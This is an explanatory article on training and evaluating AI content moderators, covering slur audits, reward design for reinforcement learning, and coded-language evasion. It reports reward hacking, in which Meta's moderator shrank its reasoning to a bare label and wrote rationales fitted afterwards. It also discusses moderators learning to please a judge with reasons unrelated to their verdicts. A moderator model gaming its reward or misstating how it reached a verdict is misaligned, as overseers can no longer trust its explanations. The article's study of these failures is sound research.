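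Missing context caused some of Perspective's largest errors. Perspective gave a high score to a post that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname, and to one that used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette. A language model might recognise the song or the slang, but it often can't determine who wrote the post, and the annotators' decisions to report posts frequently depended on that.

### What changed when the prompt explained reclaimed use

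Chance and Chang then tried to steer the models by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The F1 score for detecting reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

They conclude that only systems whose policy is in the prompt can be steered. That excludes Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which they ran only once because the output format of these systems doesn't change with the prompt. They therefore based their conclusion about these two on the systems' design, without trying to steer them.

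For the models that answered in words, the longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. Annotators had received the same instruction, but the shorter prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this shared assumption rather than the definitions. A platform can't safely assume this about every author, since outsiders use these slurs as insults.

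The definitions clearly changed the models' explanations. Words such as "camaraderie" and "pride" became common, whichever slur the models were judging. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations for calling an n-word post derogatory. Without the definitions, explanations more often mentioned features of the post, such as emoji and hashtags. An explanation that uses the policy's vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that the model has understood the post.

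### Why ShieldGemma's score went up

The clearest test of a change in policy wording used ShieldGemma. The original policy prohibited racial slurs but permitted positive references to a protected group. When Chance and Chang added a clause stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the underlying scores suggest that the model had not learned to apply the exception.

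The clause lowered the average violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma flagged posts with a probability above 0.5. With these average drops, it would correctly clear a reclaimed post that fell from 0.60 to 0.47, but it would also wrongly clear a derogatory post that fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

This general leniency helped on this corpus because most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them. Lowering all the scores therefore corrected many errors. A system that cleared all 300 posts without distinguishing between them would have an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's improved score. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), one team's entry in a 2026 competition on detecting reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, reports far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses in the competition's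 data. There, the same drop in scores would clear fewer harmless posts and could let through more attacks.

The average score fell further for reclaimed posts, so the clause may have helped the model separate the two groups slightly, but the results for individual slurs make that doubtful. For the n-word, the average fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell by 0.02 for reclaimed posts and 0.05 for derogatory ones. The overall difference must therefore come from the f-word or from a different mix of slurs in the two groups. A better test would be whether the model ranks derogatory posts above reclaimed ones more often after the change, regardless of the threshold.

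A clause allowing snowflakes in posts about winter might likewise reduce false alarms for ski resorts but make the moderator miss more drug dealers. A platform that counted only successful appeals would see the drop in false alarms but not the missed dealers, because dealers don't appeal when their posts stay up.

The audit is a better guide to this kind of mistake than to the performance of current moderators. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use context better. With only 100 posts per slur, small differences between systems mean little. Chance and colleagues chose posts that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Converting outputs to labels adds uncertainty, since Llama Guard could label a post unsafe for a reason unrelated to the slur. The paper describes Omni-Moderation both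 as a system that returns scores and as one that answered the prompt in words, so the steering result for that system needs particular caution.

### Can users foresee what a moderator will remove?

The main argument for reading rules literally is that it gives people fair notice of what is banned. Someone can check a draft against a ban on naming an illegal drug, but it is much harder to predict whether a moderator will decide that the post serves the drug trade. Gomes and Sultan report that platforms didn't explicitly prohibit advice on reducing the harm from drugs, but could still remove it by interpreting their guidelines restrictively. Someone who had read those guidelines carefully could have posted such advice in good faith.

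Predictability also affects how people write. The creators in Zhao's study already disguised harmless words as a precaution, and more people will have reason to do the same if moderators punish posts that the written rules don't cover. The annotators' disagreement about reclaimed slurs strengthens the case for literal rules, because users can't predict a decision that depends on what a word means to a community when its members disagree.

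The argument is weaker if the moderator applies a different text from the one users can read, such as the undisclosed prompts that worry Neumann and colleagues. Users would then be unable to predict the decisions of even a very literal moderator.

Critics object that literal rules miss coded harm and penalize reclaimed speech. The snowflake dealer can learn from the ban on naming a drug exactly which word to avoid. A ban on listed slurs, applied without exceptions, would remove the Greek drag queen's description of herself. A slur list can also misstate what a word means. Meta explains in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) that it removed a comment for containing "tugeges", which it translates as an insult to Kikuyu people. The Oversight Board overturned the removal and noted that the word has various colloquial meanings. A user who knew the word in an everyday sense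 had little reason to expect a penalty for hate speech.

Predictability is a good reason not to stretch a rule beyond its wording, but a weaker reason to take every post at face value. Meta's rule, for example, bans attempts to sell cocaine whether or not the seller names it, so a dealer can foresee that an offer written with a snowflake emoji is forbidden. If a moderator decodes the emoji and removes the offer, the dealer cannot fairly claim to have had no warning.

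Exceptions that depend on intent are harder to make predictable. Someone who reads Meta's policy can see that it allows reclaimed slurs, but can't predict whether a moderator will find the intention clear. Stating the intention may help, but Meta removed an image from the Brazilian series even though the series explained at length what it was honouring.

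## What are moderator models rewarded for in training?

How literally a moderator model applies a rule depends partly on its training. CoPE had only supervised training, learning from labelled examples. Many newer moderators also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a scoring rule rewards some more than others.

### Learning from scored answers

Reinforcement learning on a post starts with several rollouts, each a sampled answer together with its reasoning. Sampling involves chance, so rollouts from the same prompt can differ. For example, a model judging the snowflake post under the one-sentence drug rule might flag it as an offer of cocaine in three of eight rollouts and clear it in the other five.

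In the simplest scheme, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference label is "violation", the average reward in this group is 0.375. The training algorithm makes rollouts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Most of the systems described here use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" in this name is a technical term for the model being trained and has nothing to do with content policies.) GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

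A_i = (R_i − μ_R) / (σ_R + ε)

where R_i is the reward of rollout i, μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, σ_R is about 0.48, so each rollout that flags the post has an advantage of +1.29 and each rollout that clears it has −0.77. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model.

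The effect would be reversed if an annotator had labelled the post "no violation" because it names no drug. The rollouts that flagged it would then have an advantage of −1.29, and the others +0.77. The model would learn to clear the post, even though it had sometimes decoded the snowflake correctly.

GRPO trains a model only on differences in reward within a group. If the model reads the snowflake as weather in all eight rollouts, they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the post has no effect on training. Larger groups make this less likely. If the model decodes a post 5 per cent of the time, at least one rollout will decode it in 34 per cent of groups of eight and 96 per cent of groups of 64.

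### What happened when only the verdict counted

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of these rewards at a large platform. The researchers, who work at Meta, trained open models with seven or eight billion parameters on three moderation tasks drawn from the company's production data. They don't name the policies. Their sample prompt includes the policy, the content, and the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. Such account details could show whether a snowflake in a post refers to a drug.

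Moderation labels are slow to produce. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Reinforcement learning helps because it needs fewer labels. Models that Liu and colleagues trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples without it.

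Much of the improvement came from greater consistency. After supervised training, a model's single answers on one task were right 72 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 82 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose a correct answer it could already produce. If so, it could make a model decode a familiar emoji more reliably, but it probably wouldn't teach it a code it never decodes.

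They also tried training only on examples where the model's sampled answers disagreed with each other. F1 was 0.88 with 61 such examples, versus 0.87 with all 677. They recommend leaving out examples that the model gets wrong every time, because these may give noisy signals. However, removing only those examples left F1 almost unchanged at 0.86. A platform that followed this advice might discard its best-disguised violations, since the model could easily get a post wrong every time if it never decodes it.

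When the reward depended mainly on matching the label, performance soon stopped improving. The model's reasoning also shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it wrote little more than "true" or "false". This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers intended. Here, the designers wanted the model to reason through the policy but didn't reward it for doing so.

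As the moderator model's reasoning got shorter, another language model that checked it found fewer statements that the policy didn't support. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shorter text, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. They conclude that the moderator model hadn't become better at basing its reasoning on the policy and was increasingly writing rationales to fit a label it had already chosen. With the snowflake post, for example, a model might learn that "violation" earns the reward and then justify that label by citing a ban on drug emoji that the policy doesn't contain.

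Supervised training before reinforcement learning kept the reasoning orderly, but it also led to more explanations that sounded plausible but had no basis in the policy. The evidence that the model wrote these explanations after reaching its verdict is indirect, because the length of the reasoning and the number of unsupported statements can't show when it reached that verdict.

Shorter reasoning can be acceptable. Singh and colleagues' moderator had the same average F1 on custom policies with and without reasoning, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a reward that favours concise reasoning when the answer is correct. However, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, also needed a minimum length to keep rationales from shrinking, and suggests that simple rule-based rewards may not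 be enough to maintain their quality.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a later Meta system in which one model was trained to summarise an advertisement and the web page it links to, and another to judge from the summaries whether the advertisement was misleading. The first model received a reward of 1 if the second reached the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Because an uninformative summary would make a correct verdict less likely, the reward encouraged the first model to keep useful detail.

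Ahmed and colleagues considered a separate reward for accurate summaries but gave it no weight. They report that the label reward was enough when combined with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues had removed that penalty because their models performed better without it, but removing it may have contributed to the collapse in reasoning. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a single model with a label-matching reward, its F1 for legitimate advertisements was 72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for supervised training and 79 per cent for the two-model system.

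### Meta's four rewards

Liu and colleagues responded to the shrinking reasoning by combining four rewards:

- **Accuracy:** the final verdict matches the reference label.
- **Format:** the reasoning and the answer appear in the required structure.
- **Length:** the output falls within a target range.
- **Rubric:** a language model or human annotations assess the quality of the reasoning.

The four have equal weight, so the total is

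R_total = ¼R_acc + ¼R_fmt + ¼R_len + ¼R_rub

The judge uses a rubric to check whether the reasoning follows the instructions, is consistent with the policy and correctly applies the task's criteria. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge checks whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly. The judge's assessment becomes a single score for the whole answer.

This design partly makes up for the lack of an automatic check on reasoning. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Liu and colleagues note that moderation has no equivalent "safety compiler". A judge is a weaker check than running code. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating combined images and text, notes that free-form reasoning is difficult to check against the policy conditions that justify a verdict.

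The table shows the results on one of Meta's tasks. The brackets contain the confidence intervals for F1.

| Model | Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, format and length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | All four | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
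| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy, format and length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | All four | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Adding the rubric raised Qwen3 8B's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. Both recall and precision rose, so the model wasn't just flagging more posts. Both models improved, which makes the result more credible, but the intervals overlap and the true gain could be much smaller than 12 points. Comparing the models' verdicts on the same posts might have settled this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Even with all four rewards, 46 per cent of the posts each model flagged were not violations.

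Liu and colleagues report no results on coded posts. The higher recall could come partly from catching more coded violations, or entirely from catching more plainly worded ones. The description of the rubric also does not specify how strictly the judge reads a policy. "Consistent with the policy" could mean that every step must be based on the policy's wording, or only that the reasoning must not contradict it.

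### BLM-Guard and a critique that follows the guidelines

BLM-Guard, a moderator for short video advertisements, is also rewarded for both its verdict and its reasons. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*BLM-Guard*, 2026), most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trained it on the sum of three rewards.

The first reward, called a rule-based reward, compares the model's classification with the correct one at two levels: a broad scenario, such as illegal content or misleading marketing, and a specific type of violation, such as exaggerated income claims. The model earns 1 if both are correct, 0.5 if only the scenario is correct, and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, this reward doesn't check whether the model has cited or quoted a rule. A separate reward covers the format.

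The remaining reward is an adaptive critique. A guide model receives the moderator's reasoning, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It writes scoring principles for the case, such as whether the reasoning identifies causes clearly, and weights each one. The moderator scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on each principle, where 1 means that its reasoning and conclusion both agree with the policy.

Yang and colleagues designed the critique to cope with changing policies. The platform can give the guide model new guidelines without writing a new scoring formula. But the guide model also receives the reference labels, which would reflect the old policy until someone updated them. If the platform banned drug emoji, for instance, the moderator model would still earn the rule-based reward for matching last year's "harmless" label on a snowflake advertisement.

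The table shows how the results changed as the researchers added rewards. Strict accuracy requires both the scenario and the violation type to be correct.

| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 | Reasoning consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training with rule keywords | 78.3% | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| With the rule-based reward added | 80.1% | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| With the adaptive critique added | 91.4% | 0.969 | 0.845 |

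The critique accounted for most of the improvement, at least on the researchers' own benchmark. The consistency score needs more caution because a guide model based on GPT-4o assigned it. If the same model or a similar one supplied the critique during training, BLM-Guard may have learned to write what that judge scores highly. The policy also didn't change partway through the comparison, so the results don't show whether the critique adapts to policy changes as intended.

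The supervised stage already pushes the model's reasoning towards keywords from the correct category, such as "false marketing". As in Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, using the right vocabulary is weak evidence of understanding.

### Rewarding agreement with another model's reasons

*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating advertisements at the Chinese technology company Tencent. New rules often make old labels wrong. To correct them, the system has the model in training argue that an advertisement breaks a new rule, a second model defend the advertisement, and a third act as umpire. The umpire retrieves the relevant clauses and some labelled examples, then gives a verdict with reasons. The model in training receives a reward of 1 for matching the verdict, plus a score for how closely its reasoning resembles the umpire's.

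This training rewards reasons drawn from the policy text, but the umpire sometimes reads that text broadly. In one example, an advertisement for cosmetic surgery links the angle of a person's jaw to a place in "top social circles". The defender calls this a figure of speech, but the umpire cites the clause on anxiety about appearance and infers that the advertisement puts psychological pressure on viewers.

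Ji and colleagues also tested ARGUS on Chinese memes that express a dispirited outlook through cultural metaphors. ARGUS found 48 per cent of them, compared with 44 per cent for a model given only supervised training on the new labels. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward for reasons, because ARGUS also corrected old labels and searched for difficult examples.

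When rewards are added together, a model can earn some reward for a correct verdict with poor reasons. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which describes a model that checks requests to chatbots, instead uses a judge that gives credit only if the label is correct and the explanation agrees with both the label and a reference rationale. The judge replaced an earlier reward based on matching words because that reward was open to reward hacking. The new reward depends heavily on who wrote the reference rationale and how they interpreted the rule.

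### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI gives much less detail about Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. The company says it began with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, "rewarding the model for mirroring correct judgments from human experts", and that this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment. It doesn't publish the reward formula or say whether the experts considered a rule's purpose when its wording didn't settle a case.

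OpenAI says it put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, so it didn't reward them for how their reasoning looked. It considers understanding how these models reason about policies critical to using them well. If a judge rewards convincing reasons, a model may learn to write them whether or not they reflect how it reached its verdict. But without that pressure, nothing in training directly corrects the misstatements of policy that OpenAI warns about.

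Meta and OpenAI therefore made different choices about rewarding a model's reasons. Liu and colleagues' results don't show that OpenAI chose wrongly, because the gpt-oss models could already reason at length before the extra training, and Meta's models were much smaller. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of training with and without that reward.

### Fidelity of the label and fidelity of the reasons

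A textual-fidelity reward is given to a moderator model for verdicts or reasons that the policy's wording supports. A training system can reward verdicts and reasons separately.

How faithfully a label reflects the policy depends on the annotators. If they apply the policy's wording literally, rewarding a moderator model for matching their labels trains it to reach literal verdicts too, even if nobody checks its reasoning.

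A judge scores the fidelity of the reasons, giving a higher score when the reasoning stays within the clause it cites. For the snowflake post, a strict judge would mark down the argument that the rule is meant to stop drug sales, because the clause doesn't state that aim. It might accept the argument that dealers and buyers use the snowflake as a name for cocaine, because that argument relies on the word "name" in the clause.

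These two kinds of fidelity can conflict. Suppose annotators label the snowflake post a violation because of the rule's aim, but a strict judge gives reasoning a rubric score of 1 for staying within the rule's wording and 0 for going beyond it. Under Meta's formula, with every reward on a scale from 0 to 1, a well-formatted rollout that flags the post because of the rule's aim scores 0.75, losing only the rubric reward. A well-formatted rollout that clears it because the post names no drug also scores 0.75, losing only the accuracy reward. If every rollout takes one of these forms, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the post. If the annotators had also read the rule literally, flagging the post would score 0.5 and clearing it would score 1.

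*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, rather than social media posts. Training rewards the model for its label, which must list every rule that an agent has broken. An exact list earns 1. If the agent broke two rules, naming only one of them earns about 0.33, and naming neither earns −0.5.

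The labels in AdaGuard's data appear to follow the wording of the rules closely. Feng and colleagues explain that a failed action can break a rule against attempting an operation without breaking a rule against completing it. But their reward doesn't check whether the model's written analysis is correct. Neither does the reward for another agent-monitoring model, described in *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That reward covers the format, the choice of the right policy from a library and the final label.

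The table classifies the main systems as far as their documentation allows.

| System | Do the labels follow the wording literally? | Does the reward cover the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's four-reward models | Not stated; policy staff set the standard and expert reviewers apply it | Yes, for consistency with the policy, but the judge's strictness is not stated |
| *Summarize, Judge, Refine* | Not stated; a larger model supplied most training labels | No |
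| BLM-Guard | Not stated; the labels are categories of violation | Yes, through a critique based on the guidelines |
| ARGUS | Not consistently; the umpire cites clauses but also draws inferences | Yes, for similarity to the umpire's reasons |
| AdaGuard | Apparently | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Not stated; human experts supplied the judgments | Not stated; OpenAI didn't directly optimise the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard |

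CoPE's labels are similar to AdaGuard's, because its researchers settled disputes over labels by following the policy text. But CoPE's training was supervised, so it had no reward.

It is harder to tell whether Meta's labels follow a rule's purpose or its wording. The policy staff who set the standard probably know what each rule is for, so their few hundred examples may include decisions based on purpose. The expert reviewers then learn to reproduce that standard, perhaps with more attention to the exact wording. The paper doesn't describe how reviewers are told to label a post that defeats a rule's aim without matching its words, and those instructions would determine which verdict earns the accuracy reward.

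## Do rewards for keeping to the policy text make models miss more evasion?

The hypothesis is that rewarding a moderation model for textual fidelity leaves its ability to decode coded language largely intact but makes coverage failures more common. Such a model would still understand that the snowflake post offers cocaine, but it would be more likely to clear the post because the drug rule covers only posts that name a drug.

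Recall on coded violations is p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is the share of violations the model decodes, a is the share of decoded violations it flags, and b is the share of undecoded violations it flags. Under the hypothesis, the reward lowers a but barely changes p. The reward could also lower b, since a strict judge model would mark down a flag based only on a post looking odd.

Suppose a moderation model decodes 60 per cent of coded violations, and flags 90 per cent of the ones it decodes and 20 per cent of the ones it doesn't. Its recall is 62 per cent. If the reward lowers those flagging rates to 70 and 10 per cent, recall falls to 46 per cent. Coverage failures, where the model decodes a post but doesn't flag it, account for 12 points of the drop. The other 4 points come from posts that the model didn't decode but used to flag as suspicious. These figures assume that the test labels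 follow the rule's aim.

### A worked example with four equal weights

Meta's reward formula gives accuracy, format, length and the rubric a weight of 0.25 each. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the snowflake post, all with the right format and length. Four decode the emoji and flag the post. The judge model gives their reasoning a rubric score of 0.4 because the inference goes beyond the rule's text. The other four clear the post because it names no drug, and the judge gives their reasoning a 1. These rubric scores are invented, since Meta hasn't published how strict its judge is.

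| Part of the reward | Rollouts that flag | Rollouts that clear |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rubric | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, if the label is "violation" | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Total, if the label is "violation"** | **0.85** | **0.75** |
| Accuracy, if the label is "no violation" | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Total, if the label is "no violation"** | **0.60** | **1.00** |

Training reinforces flagging the post if the reference label is "violation", and clearing it if annotators read the rule literally and labelled it "no violation". The reward gap is 0.10 in one case and 0.40 in the other, but its size doesn't matter here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the advantages +1 and −1 in both cases.

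With the "violation" label, the total reward would favor clearing over flagging only if the rubric weight were more than about 1.67 times the accuracy weight. Flagging earns the full accuracy weight, and clearing earns an extra 0.6 of the rubric weight, so the two are equal when the rubric weight is 1 ÷ 0.6 times the accuracy weight. If format and length kept their weights of 0.25 each, the rubric weight would have to be above about 0.31 and the accuracy weight below about 0.19.

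With equal weights, even the harshest judge could only produce a tie, so a strict rubric can't train a model with Meta's weights to prefer clearing a post that annotators labelled a violation. But if annotators apply the policy literally, their labels can train the model to clear evasive posts. For a platform that uses this formula, the instructions to annotators are therefore a bigger risk than the rubric.

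The rubric still affects which flags the model learns to produce. Suppose two of the four flagging rollouts contain the argument that dealers use the snowflake as a name for cocaine, and the judge gives them 0.9 because the argument relies on the word "name". Their total is 0.975 and their advantage is about +1.55. The other two, which are based on the rule's aim, still total 0.85, but their advantage shrinks to about +0.2. The model learns to look for support in the text, which works for the snowflake but not for a post where no such argument is available.

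When all eight rollouts clear the post, the model still learns from them unless their rubric scores are also equal. Suppose six never mention cocaine and score 1, while two say that the snowflake might mean cocaine but clear the post anyway, and score 0.6 for speculating. The six have an advantage of about +0.58 and the two have −1.73, so training discourages the model from writing down the correct interpretation, even though the label is "violation". This would weaken decoding itself, at least in the reasoning, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

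BLM-Guard's training has the same gap. Yang and colleagues skip any group of rollouts whose total rewards are all equal, but they keep a group whose rollouts all reach the same wrong verdict if the critique scores differ.

### Why verdicts could change while decoding survives

Models learn most of their slang before moderation training starts, and reinforcement learning seems mainly to change which of their possible answers they give. Rewarding a model for basing its reasons on the policy text would then have little effect on whether it knows that "snow" means cocaine, and more on how it uses that knowledge.

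A related experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's final verdicts while leaving most of its judgments on individual rules unchanged. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied models that judge whether a chatbot's answer breaks a set of rules. Such a model often finds a violation when given one rule at a time, but none when given the whole set. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward Google's Gemma 4 31B for whole-set verdicts that agreed with its rule-by-rule judgments. After training, 36.4 per cent of its whole-set verdicts had changed, compared with 3.7 per cent of its judgments on individual rules.

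The parallel is loose. The researchers added a penalty to keep the individual judgments from changing, which a moderation team might not do. Their training also led the model mostly to catch violations it had missed, whereas the hypothesis predicts that models will miss more.

Meta's training suggests how a model could learn to rely on a policy's wording even when the labels follow the policy's aim. Liu and colleagues report that the reward for correct labels rose quickly and then levelled off, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the training. Once nearly all the rollouts for a post reach the right verdict, the remaining differences in reward come from the quality of the reasons. A strict judge would then spend much of the training rewarding arguments that stay close to the policy's words. This habit does no harm on plainly worded posts, where the text and the aim agree, but the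 model could carry it over to coded posts, which might be too rare in the training data to correct it. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it seems the most plausible way for the rubric to do harm under Meta's formula.

The layout of the prompt could add to the effect. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt has the model work through the policy in steps and answer each one separately, and in the example output the conclusion follows from one of those answers. If one step were "Does the post name an illegal drug?", a model could decode the snowflake, still answer "false" because the post doesn't name the drug, and clear the post. A judge that checked the reasoning for consistency would find nothing wrong.

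### Why closer reading could catch more

Recall rose in the published experiments that reward models for policy-based reasons. Meta's two models gained 10 and 2 percentage points in recall when the researchers added the rubric, although the confidence intervals overlapped. For BLM-Guard, adding the critique that follows the moderation guidelines raised recall from 87.4 to 96.2 per cent and precision from 91.5 to 97.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues say violations in advertisements are often subtle or disguised and can involve rule evasion, so the additional violations caught may well include some evasive advertisements.

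Neither study reports recall on coded posts separately, and overall recall can rise while recall on coded posts falls. Suppose a tenth of all violations are coded and a model starts with 60 per cent recall on both coded and plain violations. If the reward raises recall on plain violations to 72 per cent and lowers it on coded ones to 40 per cent, overall recall still rises to about 69 per cent. The results are evidence against a large general drop in recall, but they do not rule out a drop on coded posts.

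Rewarding models for keeping to the policy text should improve detection somewhat, because a detailed policy contains distinctions that a model wouldn't guess, and applying them will reveal violations that a vaguer sense of harm would miss. This matters most when the policy mentions coded forms. Suppose the drug rule read: "Posts that offer an illegal drug for sale are not allowed, whether they use its name, a street name, an emoji or a description." A strict judge would give full marks to a rollout that decodes the snowflake and flags the post, for a total of 1.00. A rollout that decoded it but cleared the post would lose the accuracy reward and most of the rubric reward, for a total of 0.55 if its rubric score were 0.2. Literal annotators would also label the post a violation, so the label and the rubric would no longer conflict.

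Changing a few words in the policy can therefore reverse the reward's effect. The reward strongly favours flagging the snowflake post under the broader rule, but under the narrow rule it favours clearing the post or, at best, barely favours flagging it. Meta's rule bans attempts to sell drugs and leaves open how the seller refers to them, so it has much the same effect as the broader rule without listing any forms. If most of a platform's rules are already written this way, the reward has few gaps in coverage to widen.

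CoPE offers weaker evidence because it was not trained with a reward. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it so that only adherence to the policy text would produce correct answers, and it still found more hate speech than GPT-4o did. But they also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of similar size without this training, and it had higher recall than CoPE on all six published tests. Llama found 87 to 96 per cent of the violations, but its precision was only 33 to 62 per cent, so it also flagged many harmless posts. The three models differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to establish whether fidelity to the policy text raises or lowers recall.

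### Long policies as a rival explanation

A model can also miss a violation because the relevant rule is one of many. Liao and colleagues simplified OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour to 57 rules. They then had each of six models judge the same 500 conversations between users and chatbots, both against each rule alone and against all the rules together.

For 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly when the model saw all 57 rules together rather than one at a time. It almost always found fewer violations of a rule when it saw the others too. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57.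 The share of conversations with inconsistent verdicts grew with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30 per cent with two rules to 40–80 per cent with all 57.

One of the rules that the models enforced less strictly in the full set tells a chatbot to respect the letter and the spirit of its instructions. This is slight evidence that platforms may not prevent literal reading by adding a sentence about the spirit of the rules to a long policy.

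These results complicate the hypothesis in two ways. First, a moderator that clears the snowflake post under a 30-page policy may have overlooked the drug rule instead of reading it literally, and the two errors look the same from outside. Second, the judge model that scores the rubric may also overlook the drug rule if it sees the whole policy. It could then give top marks to reasoning that ignored the rule, and the moderator would learn to ignore it. Liao and colleagues warn against using models as reward models or rubric judges without first checking how they handle many rules at once, but they didn't test how such a judge affects the model it trains.

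### Text against purpose: no vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have a standard example of a rule whose text and purpose conflict. In 1958, in the *Harvard Law Review*, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He argued that the rule plainly covers a car but may not cover roller skates or a toy car, and that a judge deciding those uncertain cases has to look beyond the settled meaning of "vehicle". Lon Fuller replied that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose. A working military truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial is a vehicle, but few people would be sure that the rule forbids it.

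Experimenters have tested the dispute with cases in which a person breaks the text of a rule, its purpose, both or neither. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave such cases to 13 language models in a series of experiments that they extended in 2026. In one scenario a park bans vehicles, and in another a restaurant bans dogs with the stated aim of stopping pets from disturbing customers. The last column of the table gives a counterpart under the drug rule.

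| What the person breaks | Restaurant case | Counterpart under the drug rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | A customer brings a noisy dog | A post names cocaine and offers it for sale |
| Text only | A customer brings a well-behaved service dog | A news report quotes a dealer's advertisement in full |
| Purpose only | A customer brings a squawking parrot | The dealer's snowflake post |
| Neither | Friends meet for lunch | A ski resort's snowflake post |

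The parrot case isolates the part of moderation that leads to coverage failures. Everyone understands that the parrot is noisy, so nothing needs decoding and the only question is whether a ban on dogs covers it.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models released in 2024 or earlier rated how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Both text and purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model. To check that the models weren't repeating published answers, the researchers wrote new versions of the cases after the models' training had ended. People and models both gave the text slightly less weight in the new versions, which the researchers hadn't expected. A second experiment used smaller and newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied the instructions and the rating scale. Text affected the ratings more than purpose did under every variation,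 but purpose always had some effect.

The balance between text and purpose varied a great deal from model to model. When the models had to answer yes or no, Claude 3 Opus classed only 18 to 24 per cent of the cases that defeated just the rule's purpose as violations, depending on the instructions about time, compared with 89 to 98 per cent of those that broke just its text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's figures were much closer, at 46 to 49 per cent and 54 to 70 per cent respectively. Both models are old, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

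More reasoning didn't make models more literal. In the latest experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five newer models and found no detectable change in most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b gave less weight to a rule's text and more to its purpose as they reasoned more. OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model from gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers also read a small sample of the models' reasoning. It usually relied on the rule's text, even when the person had defeated only the rule's purpose, and it seldom mentioned that purpose. If moderators reason the same way, a strict judge would find little to mark down, and the reward might have less effect than the worked example suggests. The rule's purpose could then also influence a verdict without appearing in the reasons, so a rubric that scores only the reasons might miss that influence.

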